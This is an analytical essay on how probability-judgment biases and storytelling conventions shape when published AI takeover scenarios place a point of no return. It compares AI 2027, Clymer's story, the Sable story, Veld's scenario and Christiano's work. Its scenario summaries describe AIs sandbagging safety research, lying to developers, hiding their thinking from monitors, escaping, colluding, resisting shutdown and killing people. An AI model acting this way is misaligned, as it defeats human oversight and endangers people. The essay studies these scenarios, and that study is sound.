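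Unpacking an event means spelling out the ways it could happen, and the resulting rise in its judged probability is called the unpacking effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found this effect when they described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of the physicians divided 100% among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

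The effect does not depend only on forgotten possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

- He dies in hospital (14% on average).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for between one and ten years (55%).
- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

These outcomes cover every possibility without overlap, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Doctors know that a patient might live for five years, but each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about. When the researchers used only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students gave averages of 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

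If a survey asked four groups about one AI outcome each (a sudden coup, a slow loss of control, a war between AI systems or a lasting human victory), the probabilities they gave could easily add up to much more than 100%, because each group would overestimate the outcome it was asked about. A question that offered only "a sharp break" and "no sharp break" would avoid much of this problem, because the two descriptions are about equally specific. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail.

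Unpacking a category by naming one of its members can lower the probability people assign to it. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students questions about broad categories, sometimes with one member named. In one question, students read about an energetic and happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Other versions used the wording "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all such questions, the average estimate was about 56% with nothing named, 57% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 45% with an unlikely one such as horses. The unlikely example lowered estimates only when it was part of the question, not when students had merely seen it in a list beforehand.

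Describing a strange route to AI takeover may lower a reader's estimate of takeover in general. For example, a reader who finds Yudkowsky's scenario of proteins that build tiny machines absurd may also judge all the other routes less likely.

### When did peace become inevitable?

Anyone who dates a point of no return has to judge when the alternatives stopped being possible. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how experts on world politics make this judgment about past events. One of their cases was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and came close to war with the Soviet Union. The crisis ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

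Tetlock and Lebow asked the experts to judge the crisis day by day in two ways. In one version, the experts estimated the chance on each day that the crisis would end peacefully. These estimates form a curve that rises to 100% at the end of the crisis, on the day peace became inevitable. In the other version, they estimated the chance on each day of an ending more violent than the real one. This curve falls to zero on the day war became impossible.

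The Cuban missile crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, so experts' estimates of the chances of peace and violence should always add up to 100%. They very nearly did when the experts judged the violent endings as a single group. Tetlock and Lebow then had experts divide the violent endings into wars that stayed in the Caribbean and wars that spread, then by the number of deaths and by whether anyone used nuclear weapons, and estimate the chance of each kind. Together, these estimates came to considerably more than the experts had given to violent endings as a whole. Adding the chance of peace brought the total well above 100%.

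The experts therefore saw war as possible for longer after unpacking it. The historical record had not changed, and they knew how the crisis ended, but the date at which they considered its outcome settled depended on whether they thought about "war" or about six kinds of war.

Unpacking can also correct hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was bound to happen. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way if they were strongly committed to a general theory of world politics and liked to have questions closed. Many experts surprised themselves when they imagined particular alternatives. But they can then give too much probability to too many alternatives, and the probabilities of competing outcomes can't coherently total 130%. Neither curve gives the true date, and Tetlock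 and Lebow define good judgment as a balance between the two ways of asking.

An author who dates a point of no return in an AI scenario faces the same problem but has no historical record. The author will tend to choose a later date after listing ways humans could still recover, such as cutting the power to data centres, turning one AI system against another or agreeing to an international halt, and an earlier date after listing ways the AI systems could already win. A thriller writer might do either, since readers feel suspense when there is one last chance and dread when it is already too late.

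The steepness of c(t), the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed, determines how much this matters. On the logistic curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a factor of e^k each month. Suppose that unpacking the human options leads an author to halve the odds at every date. The odds then reach any given level later by

(ln 2)/k months

This delays the point of no return by about five days on the curve that climbs from 10% to 90% in one month, and by more than seven months on the four-year curve. So if a scenario's point of no return moves by half a year whenever its author thinks of something else humans could try, the author is probably imagining a gradual rise, even if the plot includes a sudden coup.

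### What the modal path leaves out

Many people first try to make a scenario realistic by choosing the most likely event at each step. The resulting sequence, called the modal path, has a low total probability, as any detailed story does. Less obviously, it also leaves out events that will probably happen.

Suppose that a major shock, such as a war or a financial crash, has a 3% chance of happening in any month. In each month the most likely event is that there is no shock, by 97% to 3%, so an author who follows the modal path for 36 months will never include one. But the chance of 36 months without a shock is

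0.97³⁶ ≈ 33%

The chance of at least one shock is 67%, so the story is probably wrong about something important even though the author made the best choice at each of the 36 steps.

The modal path, in which no shock occurs, is more likely than any other complete history. A history with one shock in a named month and none in the other 35 has a chance of only about 1%. But there are 36 such histories, and together they have a 37% chance, which is higher than the chance of no shock. An author who wants to depict a typical three-year period should therefore include a shock, even though any particular date for it is unlikely to be right.

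The same arithmetic applies to a decisive defection. If the chance of one stays at 3% a month, the most likely outcome each month is that none occurs. A scenario built from the most likely outcomes therefore describes smooth change, even though a sharp break within three years is more likely than not. An author can leave out a real threshold in this way even with no dislike of drama.

The chance of a break may also grow as AI systems get stronger. Suppose it is 1% in the first month, 2% in the second if nothing has happened yet, 3% in the third, and so on. A break is then more likely than not by the end of month 12. But the modal path has no break until month 51, the first month in which a break is more likely than no break. The chance of getting that far without one is about 1.5 in 10 million. An author who used this method strictly would include the sharp break but put it more than three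 years too late.

Few authors would follow the rule so mechanically. An author who noticed the risk building up would probably put the break earlier, leaving the modal path to be more realistic. A path without surprises also leaves out shocks that might set the AI systems back, such as a scandal, a failed coup or a shortage of chips.

### A dated break and undated drift

Comparing two stories can go wrong if one is more precise than the other. Suppose that humans lose control within the next five years, with an 80% chance that it happens through a sharp break and a 20% chance that it happens through drift. If a break comes, it is equally likely to come in any of the 60 months.

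| Description | Probability |
|---|---|
| A sharp break at some time in the five years | 80% |
| A sharp break in one named year | 16% |
| A sharp break in one named month | 1.3% |
| Drift, with no further detail | 20% |
| Drift along one of 60 equally likely detailed paths | 0.3% |

Sharp breaks as a class are four times as likely as gradual drift, but a scenario that places the break in one particular month out of 60 looks 15 times less likely than drift. The difference comes entirely from the date. If the gradual scenario is also narrowed to one of 60 paths, the dated break is again four times as likely. A critic who compares a dated break with drift in general could wrongly conclude that the author gave up realism for the plot and that a gradual story would have been a much safer prediction.

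Authors can make the opposite mistake, treating their confidence in a sharp break as support for the particular break in their story, including its month, the company involved and the weapon. If an author believes that a sharp break is 80% likely, that figure covers all the ways one could happen. The chance of the break in September of the third year is 1.3%, and every further detail reduces it.

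A fair comparison between a sudden scenario and a gradual one uses the same level of detail for both. A reader can remove the dates from the sudden scenario and consider whether a sharp break will happen at any time, or add dates to the gradual one, such as the year when a government becomes unable to reverse its dependence on AI systems. If the writer of the gradual scenario cannot give even a rough date, the reason may be that the process has no clear threshold, or that a date would make the scenario easier to prove wrong.

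### Detail makes drift convincing too

The conjunction effect can make any detailed story with a clear chain of causes seem more probable, not only stories of sudden takeover, whose popularity it is sometimes used to explain. In Kasirzadeh's account of 2040, a gradual scenario, each problem makes the next one easier to believe, so a reader could overrate it for the same reasons that the forecasters in Istanbul overrated the invasion and suspension. Authors could make a story about drift seem probable by adding detail, so their preference for climaxes, if they have one, needs another explanation.

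A vague account of drift, such as "humans will gradually lose influence over the coming decades", is more probable than a detailed scenario because more futures would make it true, perhaps even one that ends with a coup. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast of 3% to 12% inflation with one of 6% to 9%. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may be more useful, and they call a good forecast a compromise between the two. An author who avoids all dates and events is making the wider kind of forecast. The author deserves some credit for caution, but the forecast's higher probability is not evidence that loss of control would be gradual.

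Readers may not notice that detail makes a scenario seem more likely. According to the unpacking principle, people discount possibilities that a description leaves unspecified, so a vague account of gradual drift can seem less likely than a vivid account of a coup, even when drift is more likely.

One finding could favour takeover plots in particular. Tversky and Kahneman argue that scenarios make people overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, compared with an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan's failure. Suppose an AI system's plan has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The plan has a 48% chance of succeeding and a 52% chance of failing. A story in which it succeeds contains seven events that all seem likely, while a story in which it fails includes one of seven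 possible mishaps, each with at most a 10% chance of happening.

This would lead people to overrate successful coups compared with failed ones. It might also lead them to overrate coups compared with drift, if drift can happen in many ways and none stands out. But a gradual story can also have likely steps. For example, a company automates a job to save money, its rivals follow, and the government comes to depend on all of them. The bias depends on how many steps a story has and how natural each one seems, and an author can control both in either kind of story.

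All of these experiments also tested people judging descriptions written by somebody else. A scenario author chooses the details, often over many months, and might become either more attached to them or more aware of how arbitrary they are. To test whether detail favours sharp breaks, researchers would need to give separate groups a sudden story and a gradual one with the same number of steps, dates and causes, and ask how likely each one is. If readers still rated the sudden story as more likely than sudden takeovers in general, and the gradual story got no such increase, the conjunction effect would be part of the explanation.

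## Text studies of turning points in successful stories

Added detail can make a gradual story as convincing as a sudden one, so if scenario authors do favour sharp breaks, they probably have another reason. One possibility is that audiences enjoy turning points. *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. John has run out of milk, so he goes to the shop to buy some. He has a goal, and one event causes another, but this is hardly a story. Then John sees terror on the cashier's face and realises he is in the middle of an armed robbery, and the reader wants to know what he will do.

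An author who wants readers therefore has a reason to include sudden changes. How much this could distort an AI scenario depends partly on whether audiences prefer stories with one decisive change or many smaller ones.

### Reversals in films, television, novels and appeals for money

*Narrative reversals and story success* (Knight, Rocklage and Bart, 2024) looked for reversals in about 30,000 texts. A reversal is a point where events turn from good to bad or from bad to good, as when Romeo and Juliet fall in love and then learn that their families forbid it.

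The researchers detected reversals from changes in emotional tone. For films, they scored each word in the subtitles using a published list, which rates "disaster" at −3.1 and "happy" at 2.7 on a scale from −4 to 4. They averaged the scores within a five-minute window and moved it through the film in 100 steps to produce a curve. An algorithm divided the curve into rising and falling stretches, and each switch between them counted as a reversal. The average film had about 14. They used the same method for the other media, with windows of three minutes for television, 10,000 words for novels and 500 words for appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe.

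In all four media, texts with more reversals or larger ones did better. The last two columns compare texts at the two extremes.

| Medium | Texts | Measure of success | Most reversals compared with fewest | Largest average reversal compared with smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3,713 | Rating on IMDb | 1.4 stars higher | 0.4 stars higher |
| Television episodes | 19,339 | Rating on IMDb | 0.35 stars higher | 0.30 stars higher |
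| Novels | 8,663 | Downloads from Project Gutenberg | 110% more | 160% more |
| Fundraising appeals | 1,133 | Reaching the goal | 39 percentage points more likely | 49 percentage points more likely |

The differences between ordinary texts are much smaller. Films with about three more reversals are rated about 0.17 stars higher, out of ten. That difference falls to about 0.09 stars once the researchers control for each film's budget, length, year, genre, age rating and average tone, and for several other measures of how its language changes. By themselves, the number and size of reversals account for about 2% of the variation in film ratings and 0.3% in television ratings.

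The best comparison is between episodes of the same television series, which usually share writers, characters and an audience. Episodes with more and larger reversals still had higher ratings, though three extra reversals were associated with an increase of only about 0.02 stars. This makes it less likely that the ratings were higher only because good shows happen to have more reversals, but the episodes with more reversals could also have had better jokes, which would raise their ratings. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause, and suggest experiments that change only the reversals in a story.

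The finding on the size of reversals is also less robust than the finding on their number. Some size estimates were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used other word lists, and the fundraising results were less consistent when they changed the window length.

### One large turn or many

Knight and colleagues tested whether people judge stories by their most intense moment and their end, as they often judge experiences. If so, a single spectacular break could be enough to make a scenario popular. Neither the size of a film's largest reversal nor the size of its final one predicted its rating, and results were similar in the other three media. The number of reversals and their average size still mattered.

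Enlarging a single reversal adds little to a film's expected rating, according to a rough calculation. The average reversal in a film measures 0.06 on the researchers' scale. If a film has 14 reversals of that size and the writer enlarges one to 0.20, the average rises only to 0.07. With the controls included, that increase is associated with a rating about 0.05 stars higher, which is less than the increase associated with three more reversals of ordinary size. In University of Toronto's *'Narrative reversal' is key to telling a great story*, Knight says that the best writers maintained both a large number of plot points and a strong build-up to each.

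This fits poorly with the idea that popular taste pushes authors toward a single treacherous turn. In its purest form, that plot has only one reversal, a plunge after years of good news. A long, steady decline has hardly any, while a story with failed defections, partial recoveries and renewed danger could easily have a dozen. Kasirzadeh's slow pathway, in which society partly recovers from each disruption until the last, would probably do better by this measure than a takeover that nobody sees coming.

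The measure also has little to do with the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed. If engineers celebrate a product launch in one scene and quarrel in the next, the tone reverses, even though the balance of power between humans and AI systems stays the same. An author can therefore include many reversals without changing when or how humans lose control.

### The usual shape of a story

Another group of researchers studied the order in which stories use different kinds of words. According to Lancaster University's *Authors’ ‘Invisible’ Words Reveal Blueprint for Storytelling*, the psychologists Ryan Boyd, Kate Blackburn and James Pennebaker analysed nearly 40,000 fictional narratives, including novels and film dialogue. They measured three processes:

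- Staging sets the scene. Its signs are articles and prepositions, as in "the house was next to the lake".
- Plot progression moves the story along. Its signs include pronouns, auxiliary verbs and adverbs, so "the house" may become "her home".
- Cognitive tension is the characters' effort to work through a conflict. Its signs are words such as "think", "believe" and "cause".

Staging starts high and falls, while plot progression rises. Cognitive tension builds toward the climax and typically peaks "around the middle-to-later parts" of a story, according to *Understanding and Measuring the Narrative Arc*, the guide to the text-analysis program LIWC. The program usually splits a text into five equal parts, so it can locate the peak only roughly.

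The pattern seems to reflect real features of plots. In Science Friday's *What Can Science Tell Us About Story Structure?* (2020), Boyd said that staging jumps in the middle of *Casablanca*, when a flashback to Paris gives the audience new background. The peak in tension may be less general. *Songs tell a story* (Alberhasky and Durkee, 2024) applied the same method to song lyrics and concluded that tension peaks in the middle, but in the larger of its collections, which had 12,280 songs, tension mostly fell from beginning to end.

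Boyd, Blackburn and Pennebaker also compared the stories with more than 30,000 factual texts. The 2,226 TED talks mostly had the same shape as the stories, except that cognitive tension kept rising to the end. Blackburn's explanation is that speakers want to leave the audience questioning what it has heard. Boyd said the patterns in newspaper articles and Supreme Court opinions were very different, although even a judge has to give some background before developing an argument.

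An AI scenario could have the typical shape for reasons unrelated to drama. Its author has to introduce the companies and the technology before describing what they do. An author who explains why an AI system deceives its developers will also use words like "think", "believe" and "cause", so measured tension will rise in that passage even if the scenario describes a gradual loss of control.

The shape does not seem to make a story popular either. According to Science Friday, Boyd, Blackburn and Pennebaker did not find that stories which followed it more closely were more popular. LIWC users are also warned not to treat a high score as a sign of quality.

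### "Point of no return" as a screenwriting term

Screenwriters have a standard plot event called the point of no return, which could tempt a scenario author to include one. In *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification*, Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata (2019) trained a computer model to find turning points in films, using a scheme with five of them. *Screenplay Summarization Using Latent Narrative Structure* (2020) attributes the scheme to a 2017 guide by Michael Hauge.

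Two people marked the turning points in plot summaries. The table gives each turning point's position as a percentage of the way through, first according to screenwriting theory and then on average in 84 summaries. The last column gives the average distance between the two people's choices in five films that both marked, as a percentage of the summary's length.

| Turning point | What happens | Theory | Average | Distance |
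|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | An event opens the story after the setting is in place | 10% | 11% | 3.3% |
| Change of plans | The main goal becomes clear | 25% | 32% | 5.0% |
| Point of no return | The main characters commit fully to their goal | 50% | 51% | 10.6% |
| Major setback | Everything falls apart, for a time or for good | 75% | 74% | 1.1% |
| Climax | The main story reaches its resolution | 94.5% | 89% | 1.5% |

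In screenwriting, the point of no return is when the characters commit themselves, so it could be years away from the point of no return in an AI takeover. If the main character is an AI system, the commitment might be its decision to deceive its developers, which is closer to the first defection. If the main characters are executives, it might be their decision to keep racing against a rival, even though they could still change their minds.

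The scheme also puts about 40% of the film between the point of no return and the climax. A scenario author who followed it closely would be unlikely to combine the two in a single event, but might put the loss of control halfway through because that is where a film would have its turn. The position alone would be poor evidence of the scheme's influence, because an author can change it without changing any dates. For example, in a 40-page scenario that covers five years, a point of no return at the end of the third year falls halfway through if the first three years take up 20 pages.

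The two people who marked turning points in the films disagreed most about the point of no return. Their choices were almost four sentences apart in a typical 35-sentence summary, compared with about half a sentence for the climax. Most of the computer models in *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (2026) were also best at identifying the climax. People who retell an AI scenario may also remember the killing but forget the month when it became unavoidable.

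This is not evidence that successful films need five turning points. Papalampidi and colleagues did not measure success, and they assumed in their instructions that every film had all five, with exactly one sentence to mark for each. A film with two or nine turning points would still have been labelled with five. *Narrative theory and the dynamics of popular movies* (Cutting, 2016) instead divides films into four acts with a few turning points and plot points. Both schemes describe a series of changes in direction, which fits the finding about many reversals better than it fits the idea of a single turning point.

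### Stories written to persuade

Films and novels are an imperfect guide to AI scenarios, since many scenario authors want to change readers' minds about a risk. The fundraising appeals are closer, because their authors also want something from the reader. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) studies arguments that are closer still. They come from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any comment that changes their mind.

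Seven students labelled the stories in 620 posts and comments and rated their features. Suspense predicted whether the students saw a text as a story better than surprise did. By the researchers' definitions, suspense comes from hints about future events, curiosity from missing details about past events, and surprise from unexpected information that makes readers revise what they thought they knew.

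An author can make the same AI takeover suspenseful or surprising, without changing its speed, by choosing when to reveal that the AI system is hiding its goals. If readers learn this early, they wait for the system to act; otherwise, the attack surprises them.

It is unclear whether any of this helps persuade readers. Nabhani and colleagues cite two earlier studies of the forum that found little connection between the mere presence of a story in a comment and whether the comment persuaded anyone. But comments there are short, averaging about 100 words in one large collection, so the result may not apply to long scenarios.

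### From audience taste to author behaviour

Inferring from these studies that an AI scenario is biased requires several more assumptions. Reversals have to cause success, and the scenario's author has to believe that they do. The author also has to want success enough to depart from what they expect to happen, and has to do so by inventing a break with human control or making it more abrupt, even though a scandal, a resignation or a failed shutdown would also give readers a reversal.

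The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a more engaging style, which is some evidence that authors care about readers, but style can change without the plot changing. Earlier drafts would be better evidence of whether audience taste shaped the plot. Audience taste would be a likely explanation for a sharp break that first appeared in a draft revised for the public, if the author's forecasts had not changed. It would be a poor explanation if the break was already in the author's private notes.

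The studies give even less reason to suspect that audience taste leads authors to hide a real threshold. A story of vague decline has few reversals, so an author who writes one probably loses some readers. The author may write it anyway because they expect a decline or want to avoid naming a date.

Audience taste could also affect which scenarios become famous without influencing any author. Suppose 50 authors write about sharp breaks and 50 write about drift, all honestly. If 20% of the sharp-break scenarios become widely known but only 10% of the drift scenarios do, ten famous scenarios will have a sharp break and five won't. Someone who had read only those 15 might conclude that authors prefer sharp breaks by two to one, when the difference came entirely from what readers chose to share.

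## Where published AI scenarios place the break

Four of the best-known AI scenarios narrate a sequence of events: the race ending of *AI 2027*, Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), the takeover story in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. Three other accounts describe drift, or start from it: *Gradual Disempowerment* and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

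The same five questions apply to all seven scenarios: when does an AI system first defect, when can humans no longer reverse the outcome, what is the most dramatic event, how many AI systems end up with power, and does the author state the threshold or leave readers to work it out?

Takeover scenarios vary mainly in how fast AI systems gain capability, how many of them share power, and what goals they have. The speed determines what the author has to explain. In a fast scenario, people have no time to respond, but the AI has to be strong enough to beat the world from a weak starting position. In a slow scenario, AI systems already run factories, companies and armies, so they need less of an advantage. But the author has to explain why people kept handing over work for years despite the warning signs, and usually blames competition between companies or countries.

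### Control lost in 2027, killing in 2030

The leading AI developer in *AI 2027* is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. OpenBrain next has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5, which the company wants to follow its rules. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead, and it deliberately does badly at some safety research and lies about some of its results.

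An older system, Agent-3, helps to catch Agent-4. It finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks, as if they had been devoting part of their ability to failing on purpose. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

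In *AI 2027*, an AI system called Agent-5 arrives in November. It hides anything that would alarm the committee and produces convincing evidence that all is well. In December, senior politicians and military leaders start consulting it, many for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

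Another two and a half years pass before the killing. In 2028 the public gets Agent-5 and the economy booms. Meanwhile, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to work together against humans, and each persuades its own government to build new weapons. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income, and they grow more trusting with every week that passes without an attack.

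The most dramatic event in the story, Consensus-1's killing of humans in 2030, therefore has no effect on who controls the world, because humans have already lost control in 2027. An author who wanted a single turning point could have had Agent-5 carry out the coup it decides against in December 2027.

In the alternative ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that connects the copies of Agent-4, questions isolated copies, catches them contradicting each other and shuts the system down. Unlike most scenarios, this one includes a version of events in which the same defection fails.

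Even in the race ending, humans have more chances after the vote. The safety team keeps sending warnings, and in November China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. The design of Agent-5 is a better candidate for the decisive moment of defection, because Agent-4 succeeds in November at something that nearly got it shut down in September, inside a data centre and without any human recognising it.

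Kokotajlo has since admitted, in remarks published with Veld's scenario, that the alternative ending is too easy on the humans. He calls it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and thinks it would probably have found a way to resist. If so, the AI's chances by October were already better than the alternative ending implies.

The date of the scenario's point of no return is also less certain than it looks. In December 2027, humans can still "likely" disconnect Agent-5 if they try, and they still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. The robots and weapons that make resistance hopeless arrive in 2028 and 2029. If humans would probably win a fight in December, they almost certainly still have some chance of winning in January.

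The date makes more sense if it reflects whether people would try to shut Agent-5 down. Officials depend on it so heavily that losing it would feel like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. On this reading, c(t), the chance that an open takeover attempt would succeed, rises over a year or more, while the chance that anyone would order a shutdown falls sharply within weeks. By naming a last month, Kokotajlo and colleagues make gradual entrenchment look a little more sudden than it is, although they do write "probably".

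In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo gave another reason why 2028 is too late. Academics or small companies might still discover how to build a trustworthy AI that year, but OpenBrain and its AI would already be far ahead and could sabotage their work.

### Secret takeovers by a single AI

Clymer's story covers about two years, starting in early 2025. A company trains a system called U3 through repeated rounds of self-improvement. Some people worry about its goals and about reasoning that nobody can follow, but the company ignores them because of commercial and international rivalry. U3 pretends to cooperate, becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its developer's computers. War and disease later kill most of humanity. As in *AI 2027*, the AI controls its developer before any open conflict, so dating the takeover from the first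 deaths would put it too late.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story begins when a company called Galvanic leaves an AI called Sable to work on mathematical problems overnight. Within an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that the company's monitoring systems no longer recognise thoughts of escape. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever reasoning solved the problems, so it repeats thoughts that it wants later versions to have. It also avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when the book appeared, because a proof would attract too much attention.

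Galvanic releases Sable to business customers a few days later. Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. Over the following months, it gathers money and human helpers and sabotages competing AI projects. It can't reach some military projects, so it causes a pandemic that weakens humanity but preserves the industry it still needs. A tenth of the population dies within six months, and robots gradually replace the missing workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself without changing its goals and becomes a superintelligence that has no use for people.

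The first defection clearly happens on the first night, but the point of no return could be the first night, the theft or the pandemic. Sable's worry about the military projects suggests that a rival AI could still have stopped it after its escape. The pandemic makes that much less likely, because people now depend on Sable for treatment and are too short of workers to refuse automation. If the pandemic is the point of no return, humans lose control months after the escape but long before the superintelligence appears.

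On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they deliberately chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the test run to superintelligence. They consider that version entirely plausible too, but thought readers would find it less believable.

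This is direct evidence that the needs of fiction can change the speed of a takeover. Here they slowed it down, whereas a critic who expects storytelling to make every break more sudden would have predicted a faster one. Yudkowsky and Soares are open about the choice, so readers can allow for it.

Their best historical example of a sudden leap is the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. The leap was sudden only to the public, since the United States had spent years building the bomb. Public knowledge can change in a day even if the balance of power has been shifting for much longer.

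Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the ending of their story as a prediction. They compare humanity to a chess player who can be sure of losing to the program Stockfish but can't foresee its moves. The comparison is reasonable for the outcome, but it leaves the timing open. Someone who loses to Stockfish still makes a particular move after which the game can't be saved, and that move may come early or late.

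AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists changes made for a retelling of the story. The adapters dropped Sable's human-like memory for simplicity. They add that a risky situation may not require a major breakthrough in how AI systems work, because more capable versions of existing technology could be enough. On this view, a sudden loss of control could happen without a sudden technical advance beforehand.

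### Rival AIs that make a deal

Veld's scenario keeps the world of *AI 2027* but changes two main assumptions: OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down.

In one scenario, a serious warning comes in mid-2027, when a hospital network uses an AI system to update the software that controls its medicine dispensers. The system removes a safety check to make the software faster, although it has identified the risk that patients could receive an overdose, and four people die. The system has no plan to seize power and is following a habit that training rewarded. The deaths make the government and the public much more willing to act.

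By September Agent-4 is secretly steering research towards its own goals and expects OpenBrain to find out. It uses its role in running the company's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which then joins forces with Deep-1, China's leading AI. In late October the US president orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4. In November Agent-4 releases itself on the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance.

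Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, estimate that a takeover attempt would have only a 10% chance of success. Waiting would make things worse for them, because the United States is using its greater computing power to improve Elara-3, an AI that does share its developers' aims. Their chance of success, c(t), therefore rises to about 10% and then starts to fall. The argument for a treacherous turn assumes that an AI's chances improve as it waits, but these AIs have good reason to act or bargain early.

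The three AIs choose to bargain after a frightening month in which an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates on 4 December, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further AI progress. They agree to divide space, with 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4 and 25% for Elara-3, which represents the United States and its allies.

The terms are surprisingly generous to the weaker side. If a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of winning everything and otherwise wins nothing, an AI that cares only about its expected share should accept any offer above 10%, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75%. Veld's explanation is that a war would kill many people, and that Elara-3, like the humans it represents, would take a smaller share to avoid the risk of losing everything. Readers who find these terms too generous might expect a harder bargain or a war.

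The deal could still break down at any time during the early months of 2028. By the end of that year, most of the world's AI chips run a new system that enforces the agreement, and the danger for the AIs has largely passed. The visible climax therefore comes about a year before the point of no return, whereas in *AI 2027* it comes two and a half years after.

In a note, Veld says the deal could plausibly survive or collapse, and that a collapse would bring a takeover attempt and a world war. Veld could not tell whether survival or collapse was more likely, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. An author's wish for a manageable plot can thus distort a scenario as much as a taste for drama can, and in this case it favored the branch without a sharp break.

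### Drift with and without a break

The first part of *What failure looks like* describes a failure that doesn't require AI systems to defect. The systems pursue targets that people can measure, and for a while people notice when a target goes wrong and correct it. As the systems become more complex, making these corrections also becomes too difficult for humans, so they hand the work to AI systems that pursue measurable targets of their own. Eventually the combined effect of all these systems works against any large attempt to fix the problem. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

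Christiano's story has a threshold, though he does not date it. A serious effort at repair would succeed early on, but later the systems that people depend on would defeat it. Christiano describes no "discrete point" at which people recognize the problem, but that does not imply that the chance of recovery declines smoothly.

Christiano came closer to naming the threshold in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, "the ship has sailed", because the workers together are much more powerful than humans. Eventually nobody can undo the change, since almost everyone who does anything in the world, including the AI workers, would oppose undoing it.

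A number like this can mark a sudden threshold or a gradual one. Growth from one billion AI workers to 100 billion takes about 6.6 doublings. If the number doubles every month, this growth takes less than seven months. If it doubles every year, it takes more than six years, and the exact moment when people lose control is much harder to identify.

The second part of *What failure looks like* does contain a sudden break. Some AI systems seek influence, and while they are weak, they gain it best by being useful. At some point society can no longer recover if many automated systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from the chaos than from cooperation, so they stop behaving as intended. Christiano describes a "rapid phase transition" in which humans totally lose control, probably with much visible destruction.

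This resembles a treacherous turn by many systems at once. Christiano adds that there might be little warning, because if people stop every small failure quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

In the comments, one reader described how drift could lead to a takeover by a single AI. In this scenario, some countries let AI-run companies merge freely because larger companies are more efficient. Eventually one AI controls a whole economy, gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and turns on them. Christiano replied that this would change the details of the picture but not the broad outline.

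According to the same reply, Christiano chose a gradual setting to show how things could go wrong in a fairly ordinary world, so that readers could separate doubts about whether the risk exists from doubts about factors that make it worse, such as very fast progress. In the essay, Christiano acknowledges that fast enough progress would make the expected outcome look more like the familiar story of a sudden takeover. An author may therefore slow a story down to make an argument clearer rather than to forecast the pace of events, while still taking faster versions seriously.

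In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose control even if AI systems never coordinated to seize power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century. If AI systems do the work, most of that money stops going to workers, who then also have less influence as customers.

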